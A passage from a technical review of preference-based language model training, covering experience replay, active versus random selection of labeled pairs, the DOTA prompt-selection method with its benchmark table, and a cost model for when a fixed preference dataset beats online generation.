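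Replay works only within limits. When Tian and colleagues simply reused a fixed share of the previous step's answers, Qwen3-4B learned more slowly and finished with worse results. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate when the effective sample size fell, which kept policy-gradient training stable with data up to 128 steps old. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) treats replay as a trade-off between how stale the data is, how varied it is and how much compute generation takes, and concludes that using only fresh answers is wasteful when generation takes a lot of compute.

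None of these replay results comes from DPO, and the savings would probably be smaller in SAPO. When generation and training alternate, halving generation time cuts total time by 40% if generation takes 80% of it, but by only 12.5% if generation takes 25%. SAPO could halve its generation by adding 32 pairs per step and drawing 64. This is worth trying only after measuring how much time generation takes.

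### Paying for labels during training

SAPO needs no preference labels, but online DPO with a judge needs a new one for every new pair. Labeling only the most informative pairs is therefore an appealing way to reduce the number of labels.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested this idea on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The alternative chose pairs at random and used the same number of labels. Active selection made almost no difference to win rates, but each cycle of labeling and training took about 20 times as long.

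Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When the model trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The random runs had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which suggests that a few runs collapsed and the rest were fine. Saving a checkpoint and restarting a failed run could take less time than slowing every cycle with active selection.

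Saving money on the judge is risky too. With the weakest judge, a small DeBERTa model, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

A developer can save more by choosing prompts before generating any responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), introduce a method called DOTA that works as follows:

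1. Generate pairs for 3% of the prompts and use them to train an embedding model, so that it places prompts together when their pairs are likely to be similar.
2. Sort all the prompts into clusters.
3. Generate and label pairs for a few prompts from the most promising cluster, update that cluster's score, and repeat until 30% of the prompts have pairs.
4. Train on those pairs, then start the next of three rounds with the updated policy.

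A reward model labels the pairs. A cluster's score is high if the policy tends to give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The method also gives a bonus to clusters it has rarely sampled, which keeps the data varied. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. The cost covers selection, generation and training.

| Prompts used | Cost (EFLOPs) | Nine objective benchmarks | Four open-ended tests |
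|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| 30% chosen by DOTA | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| All | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

DOTA performed as well as training on all the prompts, at less than a third of the cost. Results were similar on two Qwen3 models. Random selection cost almost the same as DOTA but scored 3.5 points lower on the objective benchmarks. This seems to contradict Oh and colleagues.

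The difference may come from which pairs each method selects. Oh and colleagues favor pairs with large differences in implicit reward, whereas DOTA favors pairs that the policy seems to order incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues also tested SeRA, which selects pairs by their implicit-reward margins, and found that it beat random selection by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the objective benchmarks. In both studies, then, large differences in implicit reward seem to be a poor guide for choosing pairs.

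The theory behind DOTA is weaker than its results. Zhang and colleagues argue that its score predicts the size of a pair's gradient. But their own approximation gives every pair nearly the same weight, and a large difference between two log-probabilities doesn't imply a large gradient. The score also rises when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, because longer texts have lower probabilities. Anyone using the score should check that it doesn't simply select for length.

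### When a fixed dataset is cheaper

Suppose it costs $F$ to create fixed pairs from existing good responses, and generating pairs during training adds $g$ to each run. Over $R$ runs, the fixed dataset is cheaper if

$$F < R \times g.$$

Trials of different settings and repeats with different random seeds both count as runs. Comparing seven versions of a method with four seeds each already takes 28 runs.

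By the estimates above, SAPO's extra work takes about 20 minutes on eight GPUs, which costs $8 per run at $3 per GPU-hour. If people compare 7,600 pairs for $1 each, the fixed dataset pays for itself only after 950 runs. If a judge model compares them for one cent each, the labels cost $76, and the dataset pays for itself after ten runs. These prices are only examples, but they show that the break-even point depends heavily on who supplies the labels.

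If a judge labels new pairs during training, however, four epochs need 30,400 labels, or $304 per run at one cent each, so 7,600 fixed labels from the same judge are cheaper from the first run. A suitable public dataset is cheaper still, because $F$ is close to zero. The advantage of fixed pairs grows when responses take a long time to produce, as with agents that search the web or run code. Fixed pairs also have an advantage when the hardware has no room for generation.

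Reuse works best across runs that start from the same model, because old pairs suit a later, stronger model less well. In the budget above, generating one rejected response per prompt takes about 3 million tokens for each new starting model. This generation can run in bulk, and every later run from that model can share the resulting fixed dataset.
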